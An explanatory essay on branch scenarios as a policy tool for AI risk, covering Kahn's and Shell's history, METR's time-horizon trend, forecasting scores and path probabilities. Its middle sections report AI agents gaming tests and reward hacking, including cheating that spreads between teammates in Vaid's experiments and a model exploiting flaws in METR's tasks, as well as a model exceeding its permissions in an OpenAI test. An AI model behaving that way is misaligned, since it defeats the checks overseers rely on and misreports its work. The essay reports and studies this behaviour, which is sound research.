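# Branch scenarios: using narrative futures to show policymakers AI risks that trend extrapolation misses

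## What is a branch scenario, and where did the method come from?

A branch scenario is a narrative that leaves the expected course of events at a stated point and follows the consequences step by step. Governments, think tanks and research groups write them to show policymakers risks, including those from artificial intelligence (AI), that are hard to see in a chart of current trends.

In an invented example, a benefits agency processes claims with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The agents handled 10% of claims two years ago, 20% last year and 40% this year, and a human clerk signs off every payment. The agency's planners expect the share to reach about 80% next year under the same rules. Then a backlog builds up over a busy winter, and the director must decide whether to drop the sign-off. If she keeps it, claimants wait longer and the newspapers complain,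 but when a software update introduces an error in the spring, a clerk catches it within a day. If she drops it, the backlog clears in a week, and the agency moves its clerks to other work, where some of them leave. The same update arrives in the spring, and nobody notices the error for two months. By then the agency has underpaid 60,000 households and has too few people left who can process claims by hand.

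The planners' baseline, meaning what they expect to happen if present trends and policies continue, is that the agents will handle 80% of claims with a clerk still signing off. They got the 80% figure by trend extrapolation, which means projecting a measured quantity forward by assuming it will keep changing as it has. The director's decision is the branch point, the event or decision at which two or more paths separate. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, that someone can later score against events. Two examples are "The agents will handle at least 75% of claims by December" and "There is a 10% chance that the director drops the sign-off". The story of the 60,000 households is not a forecast, because its author claims only that each step could follow from the one before.

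The agents' share of claims can be the same on both paths, so a planner who tracked only that number could forecast it exactly and still see nothing go wrong. The paths differ in a rule and in who still works at the agency, and the planner measured neither. An invented example can be made to fit the method, so this one shows how the method is supposed to work but is not evidence that it does.

### Three questions a scenario can answer

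Börjeson and colleagues (2006) note in *Scenario types and techniques* that some researchers use "scenario" for a picture of a future state and others for an account of how events unfold. They sort scenarios by what the user wants to know. A predictive scenario answers "what will happen?", an explorative one "what can happen?" and a normative one "how can we reach a given target?". For the benefits agency, a predictive scenario might project the caseload under next year's budget. The winter backlog story is explorative. A normative scenario would start from a goal, such as ensuring that no household is underpaid for more than a week, and work back to the rules and staffing needed.

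The borders between these categories are fuzzy. Börjeson's typology splits each category in two, and FoAM's reference page *Scenario methods* lists "what if" scenarios under the predictive heading. A branch scenario looks a lot like a "what if". The difference is whether the author claims that dropping the sign-off will lead to mass underpayment or only that it could, and authors do not always make clear which they mean.

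Branch scenarios for policymakers are mostly explorative, as the UK government's AI scenarios are. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, judged this type the most suitable for AI governance and for assessing AI's effects on society. They asked news consumers, technology developers and content creators in the European Union to write stories of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news environment in five years' time, and analyzed the answers of 119 people. The best tenth of the stories earned a bonus for being creative, specific, believable and plausible, but not for accuracy, which could not be judged in advance.

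Some branch scenarios mix the types, which Börjeson and colleagues allow within a single study. *AI 2027*, a widely read narrative from 2025, follows its authors' best guess for most of its length and then splits into two endings, so it is part prediction and part exploration. An author who also recommends how to reach the better ending adds a normative part. Readers need to know which part they are reading because each can fail in a different way. A prediction fails when events turn out otherwise, while an exploration fails if its steps could not have happened or if its author left out the path that mattered.

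### Kahn's branching points

The method began in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Herman Kahn and his colleagues there wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, for which no trend line existed. Millett (2009) writes in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* that the exercise convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many outcomes, some of them desirable. Kahn insisted that the sequences were hypothetical and put no probabilities on them.

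Kahn later set out his reasons in *The Use of Scenarios* (1967), a text adapted from *The Year 2000*, his book with Anthony Wiener. He defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation, and argued that writing one gives the analyst a feeling for "the branching points dependent upon critical choices". He worried about what he called carry-over thinking, the habit of picturing a distant year as much like the present even when everyone agrees that it cannot be. He also thought that analysts who work in the abstract can too easily avoid details. Because no single set of details seems worth working through, they work through none, when even a few arbitrarily chosen cases would teach them something. Where real cases are scarce, as with nuclear war, invented ones can partly replace them.

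Critics told Kahn that only a paranoid mind could think up such plots, and that scenarios could be unrealistic enough to mislead. He replied to the first criticism that plenty of such events happen in the real world and planners have to prepare for them. To the second, he asked how critics could be sure a scenario was unrealistic when nobody knew the future, and added that even an unrealistic scenario can help a discussion, if only by showing that some possibility is unrealistic. That last reply is too easy, because if a scenario is useful whether or not it is realistic, it is hard to say what a bad one would look like. Kahn also conceded in an aside that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they do not focus on, so it matters a great deal who chooses the focus.

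### Wack's scenarios at Shell

After Kahn left RAND and founded the Hudson Institute, the corporate planners Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell came to him to find out whether scenarios would work for business. Millett argues that both men changed the meaning of "scenario" from Kahn's sequence of events to one of several alternative end states, regardless of the steps that led there. Branch scenarios about AI use the word in Kahn's older sense. The change was perhaps less sharp than Millett suggests, since Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, found in Wack's papers that Shell's planners drew their futures as a river delta that splits into branches.

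Shell had planned since 1965 with a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which looked six years ahead. By Turnbull's account, it extrapolated from past performance and could not anticipate events such as the founding of OPEC, the cartel of oil-producing states, in 1960. Longer-range studies inside the company then suggested that the expansion everyone was planning for could not continue. In *Scenarios* (*Harvard Business Review*, 1985), Wack recounts that his first set of scenarios for Shell, in 1971, had a "surprise-free" baseline taken almost entirely from the old system, plus variants with higher taxes on oil, slower growth, or more coal and nuclear power. He says top managers found the set reasonable but had no idea what to do with it.

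Wack decided that he had put numbers on obvious uncertainties without explaining what drove them, so his team turned to what each player in the oil market wanted. By an oil company's logic, Saudi Arabia would be pumping 20 million barrels a day by 1985. But the Saudi government could not usefully spend that much revenue, and oil in the ground was a safer store of value than money in a bank because inflation and devaluation were eroding currencies. The team examined the other exporters in the same way and concluded that no country had both ample reserves and the ability to make good use of the income, a limit on their willingness to sell that a demand curve could not show.

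The scenarios of September 1972 came in two families. In the A family, supply broke down around 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation, and the versions differed in how companies and governments responded. In the B family there was somehow enough oil. Wack did not believe in the B family; he wrote it to make managers look at what their own plans required. One version, the "three miracles", spelled this out:

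- Explorers would have to find enough oil in every major province at once. Shell's own staff put the chance at 30% for each province taken singly. (For just three provinces, if the odds were independent, that already comes to less than 3%.)
- Producing countries would have to run down their reserves for the consumers' convenience.
- With no spare capacity left anywhere, there could be no war, accident or unexpected peak in demand.

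Wack's cleverest move here was probably to write out the baseline, which managers had never had to defend, as a step-by-step story. It then seemed more far-fetched than the alternatives.

Shell's management adopted scenario planning and agreed to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries, but within months Wack found that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centers were acting on the scenarios. He concluded that managers act on a mental model of the world, which he called their "microcosm", and that a report has no effect unless it changes that model. His team had been trying to write scenarios that would not embarrass them in hindsight, but now they set out to change the assumptions of the people who made the decisions. The 1973 scenarios therefore treated the disruption as certain in everything but date and size, and described what it would mean for each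 group of managers. Those in exploration would lose most of their concessions, and those in refining would soon be working in a low-growth industry. For anyone inclined to wait, Wack added two "phantom" scenarios in which the shock came 5 or 15 years late, so that Shell could estimate how much it would regret having prepared too early. The embargo came in October 1973, about two years before the date in the 1972 scenarios.

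### How far the success story is Shell's own

The story is usually told as a success, in which Shell's leaders had already worked through the disruption by the time it arrived. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) repeat this version in *Polyscene*, a paper on automating scenario planning. Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the story. Wack was describing his own work. Shell (2013) claims, in a history of its own scenario team, that the 1973 scenarios brought financial gains "running into the billions of dollars" from refineries sold or not replaced. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, offers his account as personal experience with Shell and other organizations.

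Wack claimed less for the scenarios than many who retell his account. Besides giving the figure of one third, he admits that the events of October convinced any managers who still had doubts, which an embargo would have done without any scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, go further and write that Shell ignored its first scenarios because a small group of planners in London had not involved enough senior leaders.

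Historians who have worked in the archives are even more skeptical. In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson (2021) describes a "mythologization" of the scenarios by Wack's disciple Peter Schwartz, who turned them into a consulting business, and notes that Shell paid the economic historians who wrote its corporate history. She also argues that Shell used scenarios to promote a future in which it would prosper, and that the first batch went to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC. An official who receives a scenario therefore has good reason to ask who paid for it. Turnbull reports that another historian, Bretton Fosbrook, doubts that the scenarios affected Shell's operating strategy at all and sees the method as more a product of business schools than of business history. Turnbull partly disagrees, because Wack's papers show that the scenarios had some influence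 on the company.

Even that influence is hard to credit to the scenarios alone, because nobody can know what Shell would have done without them. Turnbull describes a retreat at a monastery in Lurs, France, where Wack and his colleague Edward Newland decided to frustrate Shell's senior executives for four or five days, until the tension broke and they stopped resisting. Other oil companies were also warning governments of shortages, and Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* mentions a BP study that forecast a supply squeeze by OPEC members.

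The archives support the claim that in internal documents from 1972, Shell's planners described an oil shock with political causes that the company's planning system could not represent. Wack's team briefed the governments of the main oil-consuming countries and came away convinced that they would react only after a shock had happened. Turnbull finds that scenario thinking did shape the British response once the crisis had begun, though indirectly and partly through oil-company staff on loan to the government.

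It is also somewhat odd to celebrate Shell for foresight when the method's practitioners say that foresight was never the point. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell-style scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future". If so, the accuracy of a prediction, including Shell's correct call in 1973, is weak evidence for or against the method.

### The two claims for the method

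Advocates of branch scenarios make two claims, and the Shell case supports one better than the other. The first is that writing out a path step by step reveals risks that projections miss. The oil producers' motives are a fair example, though BP's analysts reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) gives reasons to expect something similar for AI, because past trends are a poor guide where change is non-linear, feeds back on itself or may jump. He also says that no tool, including scenarios, can reliably predict AI's future.

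The other claim is that scenarios move decision-makers to attend to those risks. Shell's record is much weaker evidence for this, as Wack knew. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) quotes him as saying of the change in perception he sought that "more often than not it does not happen". The paper adds that, more than forty years after the embargo, researchers had yet to establish substantial evidence that scenario planning develops decision-making. Either claim can be true of a scenario without the other. In 1972 most of Shell carried on as before despite an accurate warning, and a gripping story about something that could never happen might have led the same managers to act.

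## What risks can trend extrapolation miss?

The best-known trend line in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates each agent's chance of success to the time the people needed. An agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this figure measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended.

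The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) puts the horizon at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or one doubling about every three months. At that pace, the horizon would reach about 92 hours in November 2026 and 180 hours, more than four weeks of full-time work, by February 2027.

In November 2026, METR published new results, using longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a press report on these results, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the projection was more than double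 the reported length.

The forecast depends heavily on which period of past data the planner extends. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025 and 210 days over the longer record. At those rates, a time horizon of 12 hours in February would reach 49 or 30 hours by November, respectively. Starting the trend at 4 minutes also overstates progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get barely any harder for AI as their human time goes from 2 minutes to 30, so nearly three of the seven and a half doublings from 4 minutes to 12 hours required little improvement in AI ability.

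The measurements are also uncertain, though the growth rate is more reliable than any single time horizon estimate. The 12-hour figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

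### What an accurate line would still leave out

Even if the trend line had been exactly right, a minister who knew the figure it predicted would still not know who had the systems, how their rivals would respond or whether the systems would stay under control. METR's chart covers public models, and METR warns against treating it as a complete record of the most capable ones.

More capable models are not necessarily easier or harder to control. OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks go beyond what they have permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. In this single test, run by the developer, a planner who assumed that stronger models overstep more would have predicted the wrong direction. Misbehavior can also distort measurements of capability. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws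 in METR's tasks so often that METR (2026) estimated its time horizon at 11 hours when counting those attempts as failures, 71 hours when discarding them and over 270 hours when counting them as successes.

The trend line also does not apply neatly to ordinary work. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, estimates derived from METR's measure were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' own.

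### Feedback

Until recently, people did nearly all AI research, and extrapolating from that period assumes they will continue to. If AI systems take over part of the work, better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Because growth compounds, a faster pace can make a large difference within a year. A quantity that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, but if the doubling time falls to six weeks, it grows about 256-fold.

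METR looked for signs that AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the speedup. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

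The loop could still stall. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three links: more capable models supply more research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and the effort yields more capable models. He considers METR's finding strong evidence for the first link. But experiments also need computing power, and a lack of it may later limit how much the extra labor adds, so he regards runaway progress as far from inevitable.

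A modeler can represent a feedback loop with a curve as well as a story, but cannot detect the loop in data from before it takes hold. METR tried fitting a hyperbola, which eventually outgrows any exponential, to data on models released up to March 2025, but a plain exponential fitted much better.

### Thresholds

A measured quantity can rise smoothly while its consequences jump. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gives a possible example in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a team can split a month-long project into parts. Once agents can consistently do 80-hour tasks, they might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the parts. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months.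 If she is even roughly right about the principle, going from 40 to 80 hours matters far more than going from 20 to 40, even though the two steps are the same size on METR's chart.

Evaluators often cannot tell how close a model is to a threshold. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, the results were consistent with a model roughly on trend, but the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR (2026) thought full automation of AI research was unlikely with a later version, Claude Mythos 5.2, but was uncertain. An official could not have learned from the trend line that full automation was the important question.

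### Strategic reaction

Wack's team anticipated the oil shock by asking what the producers wanted, and AI developers and governments have motives too. A company that falls behind may cut back on safety testing to catch up. In Take-Off, the fastest of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, developers neglect safety as they race. A leading company also has reason to hide how it got ahead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details might help competitors move faster.

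Secrecy then affects the chart officials see. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that argument fails when Anthropic's internal models are included. Governments relying on public data could therefore notice an acceleration late because of how the companies reacted to one another. A scenario writer has to deal with this, since each character can act only on what they know at the time.

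### Interaction

Some risks appear only when factors combine. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but agents could still submit correct code or report the fault. When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

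A safety team that tested agents one at a time would expect about seven cheats from a hundred agents. That estimate could be badly wrong even if the team's measurements were correct. Catching cheats also did not prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. In networks of 256 agents where Vaid planted a single persistent cheater, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

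Warnings from honest agents helped, but how much depended on how an earlier cheat was labeled. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted. Someone writing a scenario about an office full of agents could branch the story on whether an automated check accepts the first cheat.

The results do not give a rate for real workplaces, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The wording of the instructions also mattered. When an added sentence said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty shared record did. Models also differed, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted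 cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which unwanted behavior seems to have spread through a swarm of agents. It is unclear how strongly it spread, because the agents who came across the others' messages were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

A narrative can suggest that agents might corrupt one another, but someone still has to test whether they do. In this case, an experiment established the effect.

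### The case for trusting the line

Scenario writers still have reason to take the trend seriously. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that AI would improve very fast in 2025 because developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. On those arguments, the horizon might reach 8 hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no large jump.

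Others expected a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January 2026 method update, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by November. Both arguments gave a plausible reason to expect a break from the trend, but extrapolating the trend has so far been more accurate than either.

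Cotra's own forecast is a well-documented underestimate. In January 2026 her median guess for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The best model at the time managed about 5 hours. Weeks later a new model reached about 12 hours, and she raised her guess to over 100. By November the reported figure was about a working week, well above her January median but well below her revised guess. The long-run trend implied less than 20 hours, which would have been an even larger underestimate. Extrapolating the pace of 2025 would have come closer than her January median, since doubling every 135 days from 5 hours in late November 2025 gives about 33 hours a year later. Forecasters have made larger errors. AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade before forecasters in 2021 had predicted, as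 Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

Extrapolation has failed too. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to project that, by the end of the decade, models would reach a time horizon of 30 minutes on tasks done without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra has probably reached that already. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes.

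These cases support starting from the recent trend and asking anyone who departs from it to name a cause, though there are too few of them to show how often each approach does better. Ideally, that person would also say what readers should see, and by when, if the cause is at work. All of the cases concern how capable AI will be, and a good record at projecting capability is little evidence that trend extrapolation can predict whether developers will hide their results or agents will copy one another's cheating.

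Trend extrapolation works better than a narrative when harm grows roughly in step with something measurable and whatever drove past growth is likely to continue. For example, a narrative would add little to a forecast of how soon AI agents will manage week-long software jobs with checkable answers. Risks that involve feedback loops or thresholds need both methods. A modeler can plot the loop, or mark the threshold if anyone knows where it is, but it takes a narrative to explore how people might respond once they notice. Racing, secrecy and the spread of bad behavior among agents depend on who does what and in which order, so they need a narrative, backed by an experiment where possible. Such a narrative can often keep the charted capability trend and branch on a rule or a rival's decision instead.

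## How does a scenario differ from a forecast?

An official who reads a story about an AI company overriding its own safety staff will probably want to know how likely that is. A forecaster tries to answer that question, while a scenario writer usually explains how the override could happen and what would follow.

A forecaster needs a question with a definite answer. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, apply a "clairvoyance test", in which someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. "Will the agents handle at least 75% of claims by December?" passes this test, but "Will I fall in love?" does not. Many of the questions that matter most to officials also fail. Forecasters can estimate the probability that Vladimir Putin will leave power within two years, but that probability doesn't describe how his departure would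 affect relations with the United States.

Economists at the US Federal Reserve have produced both forecasts and scenarios for decades. *Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020* (Herbst, Konzem and Scofield, 2026) collects 1,265 scenarios that the staff gave to the committee that sets interest rates. The staff's baseline forecast was the path they thought most likely. For each scenario, they changed an assumption, such as the price of oil, and worked out what would happen to growth and inflation, usually without saying how likely the change was. Readers could not infer that likelihood from the number of scenarios either, because the staff did not write a larger number of pessimistic scenarios when they thought the risks to growth were mostly on the downside.

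A decision-maker can use a forecast to decide how much to stake on an outcome, and a scenario to work out what to do if it happens. Scenarios can also stay useful for longer. In December 2024, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell answered a reporter's question about tariffs by referring to scenarios his staff had prepared years earlier. An equally old forecast of whether tariffs would rise would have been little help.

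### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to score probability forecasts comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were playing the scoring system instead of saying what they expected. He proposed this score:

P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, fᵢⱼ is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome j on occasion i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. (Many people now count only the "yes" outcome of a yes-or-no question, which halves the score.)

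Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the director of the benefits agency drops the sign-off. The forecaster scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if the director keeps it and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if the director drops it.

Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but announces f, the expected score on a yes-or-no question is 2(f − p)² + 2p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the announcement, and it is zero only when f equals p. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The actual forecaster scored 0.19, so he could to some extent tell wet days from dry ones.

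A long record can expose a bad forecaster, even though a single event cannot prove a 10% forecast wrong. In a series of 85 forecasts, Brier found that when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Tetlock found milder overconfidence among political experts: events they called certain happened 80% of the time. Scoring forecasts also lets people learn. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, cites a study in which untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing and those with an hour's training were 41% more accurate. The same review found little evidence that scenario methods work, partly because their practitioners have shown little interest in testing them.

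Nobody can compute a Brier score for a scenario without probabilities, because the formula requires a forecast probability. If the director keeps the sign-off, that doesn't prove the story about 60,000 underpaid households wrong, because its author never predicted that she would give it up. A critic has to attack the story's steps or omissions instead.

Researchers can also check afterwards how close a set of scenarios came. For each meeting from 2000 until the pandemic, Herbst and colleagues compared the baseline and the scenarios with actual growth and inflation a year later. The baseline was closest only 16% of the time, compared with about 14% expected by chance. The closest scenario often described the right kind of problem, such as "Housing Slump" in June 2006, but even the closest ones badly underestimated the financial crisis.

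This does not show that the committee should have ignored the baseline. Even if the baseline is the best single guess, one of the six alternatives spread around it will often turn out to be more accurate, and nobody knew in advance which one. A fairer test of the set is whether it roughly covered the range of actual outcomes, and before the pandemic it mostly did.

### How probable is a story?

A scenario's author can assign a probability to each branch. Suppose an analyst writes a story in which AI systems quickly take over most AI research, the leading company is only just ahead of a rival, and its managers release a new system over the objections of their safety staff. She estimates a 0.5 chance of fast automation, a 0.6 chance of a narrow lead if automation is fast, and a 0.4 chance that managers override the objections if both are true. The probability of the whole path is 0.5 × 0.6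 × 0.4, or 0.12.

Managers could also override warnings in other circumstances. They have less reason to do so with a comfortable lead, so she puts the chance at 0.2. If automation is slow, she puts it at 0.05.

| Path to the same harm | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fast automation, narrow lead (the written story) | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Fast automation, comfortable lead | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.04 |
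| Slow automation | 0.5 × 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Any of these | | 0.185 |

Each probability has to be conditional on the steps before it. If she had used the overall chance of an override, 0.185, for the last step of her story, she would have got 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.185, or about 0.056. That is less than half the right answer, because racing makes overrides more likely.

Now suppose she adds that the decision falls in March, with probability 0.1, and that an engineer resigns over it, with probability 0.3. The story's probability drops to 0.0036, but the risk it illustrates is still 0.185, about fifty times higher. A critic who says the story will never happen is almost certainly right, but it would be a mistake to treat that as much evidence about the risk. The opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, is to judge the detailed story more probable than the simple event.

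The branches also show where a policy might help. If a new rule cut the chance of an override from 0.4 to 0.1 when the lead is narrow, the total would fall from 0.185 to 0.095. That result depends on the analyst's guesses, but an official can dispute each guess separately.

*AI 2027*, whose stated aim was predictive accuracy, faced this problem of detail. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says the team tried to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen. They made themselves name the specific goals that their fictional AI systems would develop, although he recalls giving those goals only about a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

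Choosing the likeliest event at every step can produce a story with no surprises, even when at least one surprise is likely overall. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. The best guess for any given month is that nothing strange happens, so a story made only of best guesses contains no strange events. But over two years, if the months are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. He thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few strange events, though he notes that each one would have given critics something unlikely to point at.

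### The most likely year and the median year

Dates cause a similar confusion. Suppose a forecaster gives some AI milestone a 30% chance of arriving in 2028, 15% in each of 2029 and 2030, 10% in each of 2031 and 2032, and 20% later or never. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028. The median, the point by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2030, because the total probability is 45% by the end of 2029 and 60% by the end of 2030. The median is later than the mode because the milestone can't arrive much earlier than 2028 but could arrive much later. A writer who accepted this forecast could set a story in 2028 because it is the most likely year, and still think there was a 70% chance that the milestone would not arrive that year.

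While the team was writing *AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for the year of the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because it was still his most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change", according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post announcing the scenario.

Newspapers later reported that the AI 2027 team had pushed back its prediction. In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that several of these articles had compared the team's old mode, 2027, with newer figures based on medians. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence had moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years, and counting from 2027 instead adds a year to the apparent delay. Some articles also implied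 that the team had been confident about 2027. The team had said otherwise, but admitted that it had not shown the old medians or the new mode very prominently.

### Should a scenario carry probabilities?

Many scenario writers deliberately leave out probabilities, as Kahn did and as the UK government did in its AI scenarios. Their best argument is deep uncertainty. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a situation in which decision-makers cannot agree on how the system works, which outcomes matter or what the odds are. A precise probability would then suggest knowledge that nobody has. In a RAND book described in Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes reject the question "What will the future bring?" as unanswerable and instead study the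 long-term effects of today's choices.

Some central banks take a similar view. In April 2025 the Bank of Canada dropped its usual baseline forecast and published two scenarios without probabilities, because it thought US trade policy was too uncertain for a single forecast. In April 2026 the Bank of England replaced its baseline with three scenarios during an energy shock. Scoblic and Tetlock, who want more forecasting, concede that the best forecasters do little better than random guessing on events three to five years away.

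Others reply that officials need odds anyway. In *Geopolitical Forecasting How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future*, Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) note that in 1973 Henry Kissinger described policymaking as making complicated bets and asked for the "relevant betting odds". Scoblic and Tetlock cite a RAND report that describes four futures for China in 2050, from "Triumphant" to "Imploding". It is hard to know how to respond to a China that might rise, fall or do anything in between. When an author gives no probability, readers supply their own. The coverage of *AI 2027* suggests that they may do so even when figures have been published, if those figures are hard to find.

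How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose two analysts put the chance of fast automation at 10% and 90%, and agree on everything else in the example above. They would then put the chance of an override at about 8% and 29%. Suppose also that an outside review of each new system would cost $10 million and reliably prevent the $200 million loss from an override. If only money counts, the review is worth buying whenever the chance of an override is above 5%, so both analysts should support it despite their disagreement. If the review costs $40 million, the threshold rises to 20%, and only the second analyst should support it.

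Officials can often act without an agreed probability, as the skeptics say, and a range is better than 0.185, which implies too much precision. But an official who pays $40 million for the review is acting as if the chance is above 20%, even if no one states it. It seems better to write the number down, and to estimate the probability of the harm rather than of the story.

### Joining scenarios to forecasting questions

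Scoblic and Tetlock propose using both methods. Planners first write several scenarios for the distant future. For each scenario, they look for events that would show fairly soon whether the world is heading toward it, and turn these events into a cluster of questions that pass the clairvoyance test. Forecasters put probabilities on the answers and update them, and the planners revise the scenarios as the results come in.

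For "Triumphant China", their sample questions included whether China would control the island of Itu Aba in the South China Sea at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. If forecasters raised the chance of China controlling the island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy would want to know at once. One change should not settle an argument about 2050, but if forecasts across the whole cluster of questions moved the same way, Washington might reconsider its strategy. Officials would also get a warning before any of the events happened.

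The method works only if the answers are more likely in one future than in another. In the AI example, the analyst might ask whether a leading developer will report by June that AI does most of its research. Suppose she thinks a "yes" is 60% likely if automation is fast and 20% likely if it is not. A "yes" would raise her estimate of the chance of fast automation from 50% to 75%, and of an override from 18.5% to about 25%. A "no" would lower them to 33% and 14%. If she thought a "yes" was equally likely in both cases, she would learn nothing about the risk from the answer, however accurately people forecast it.

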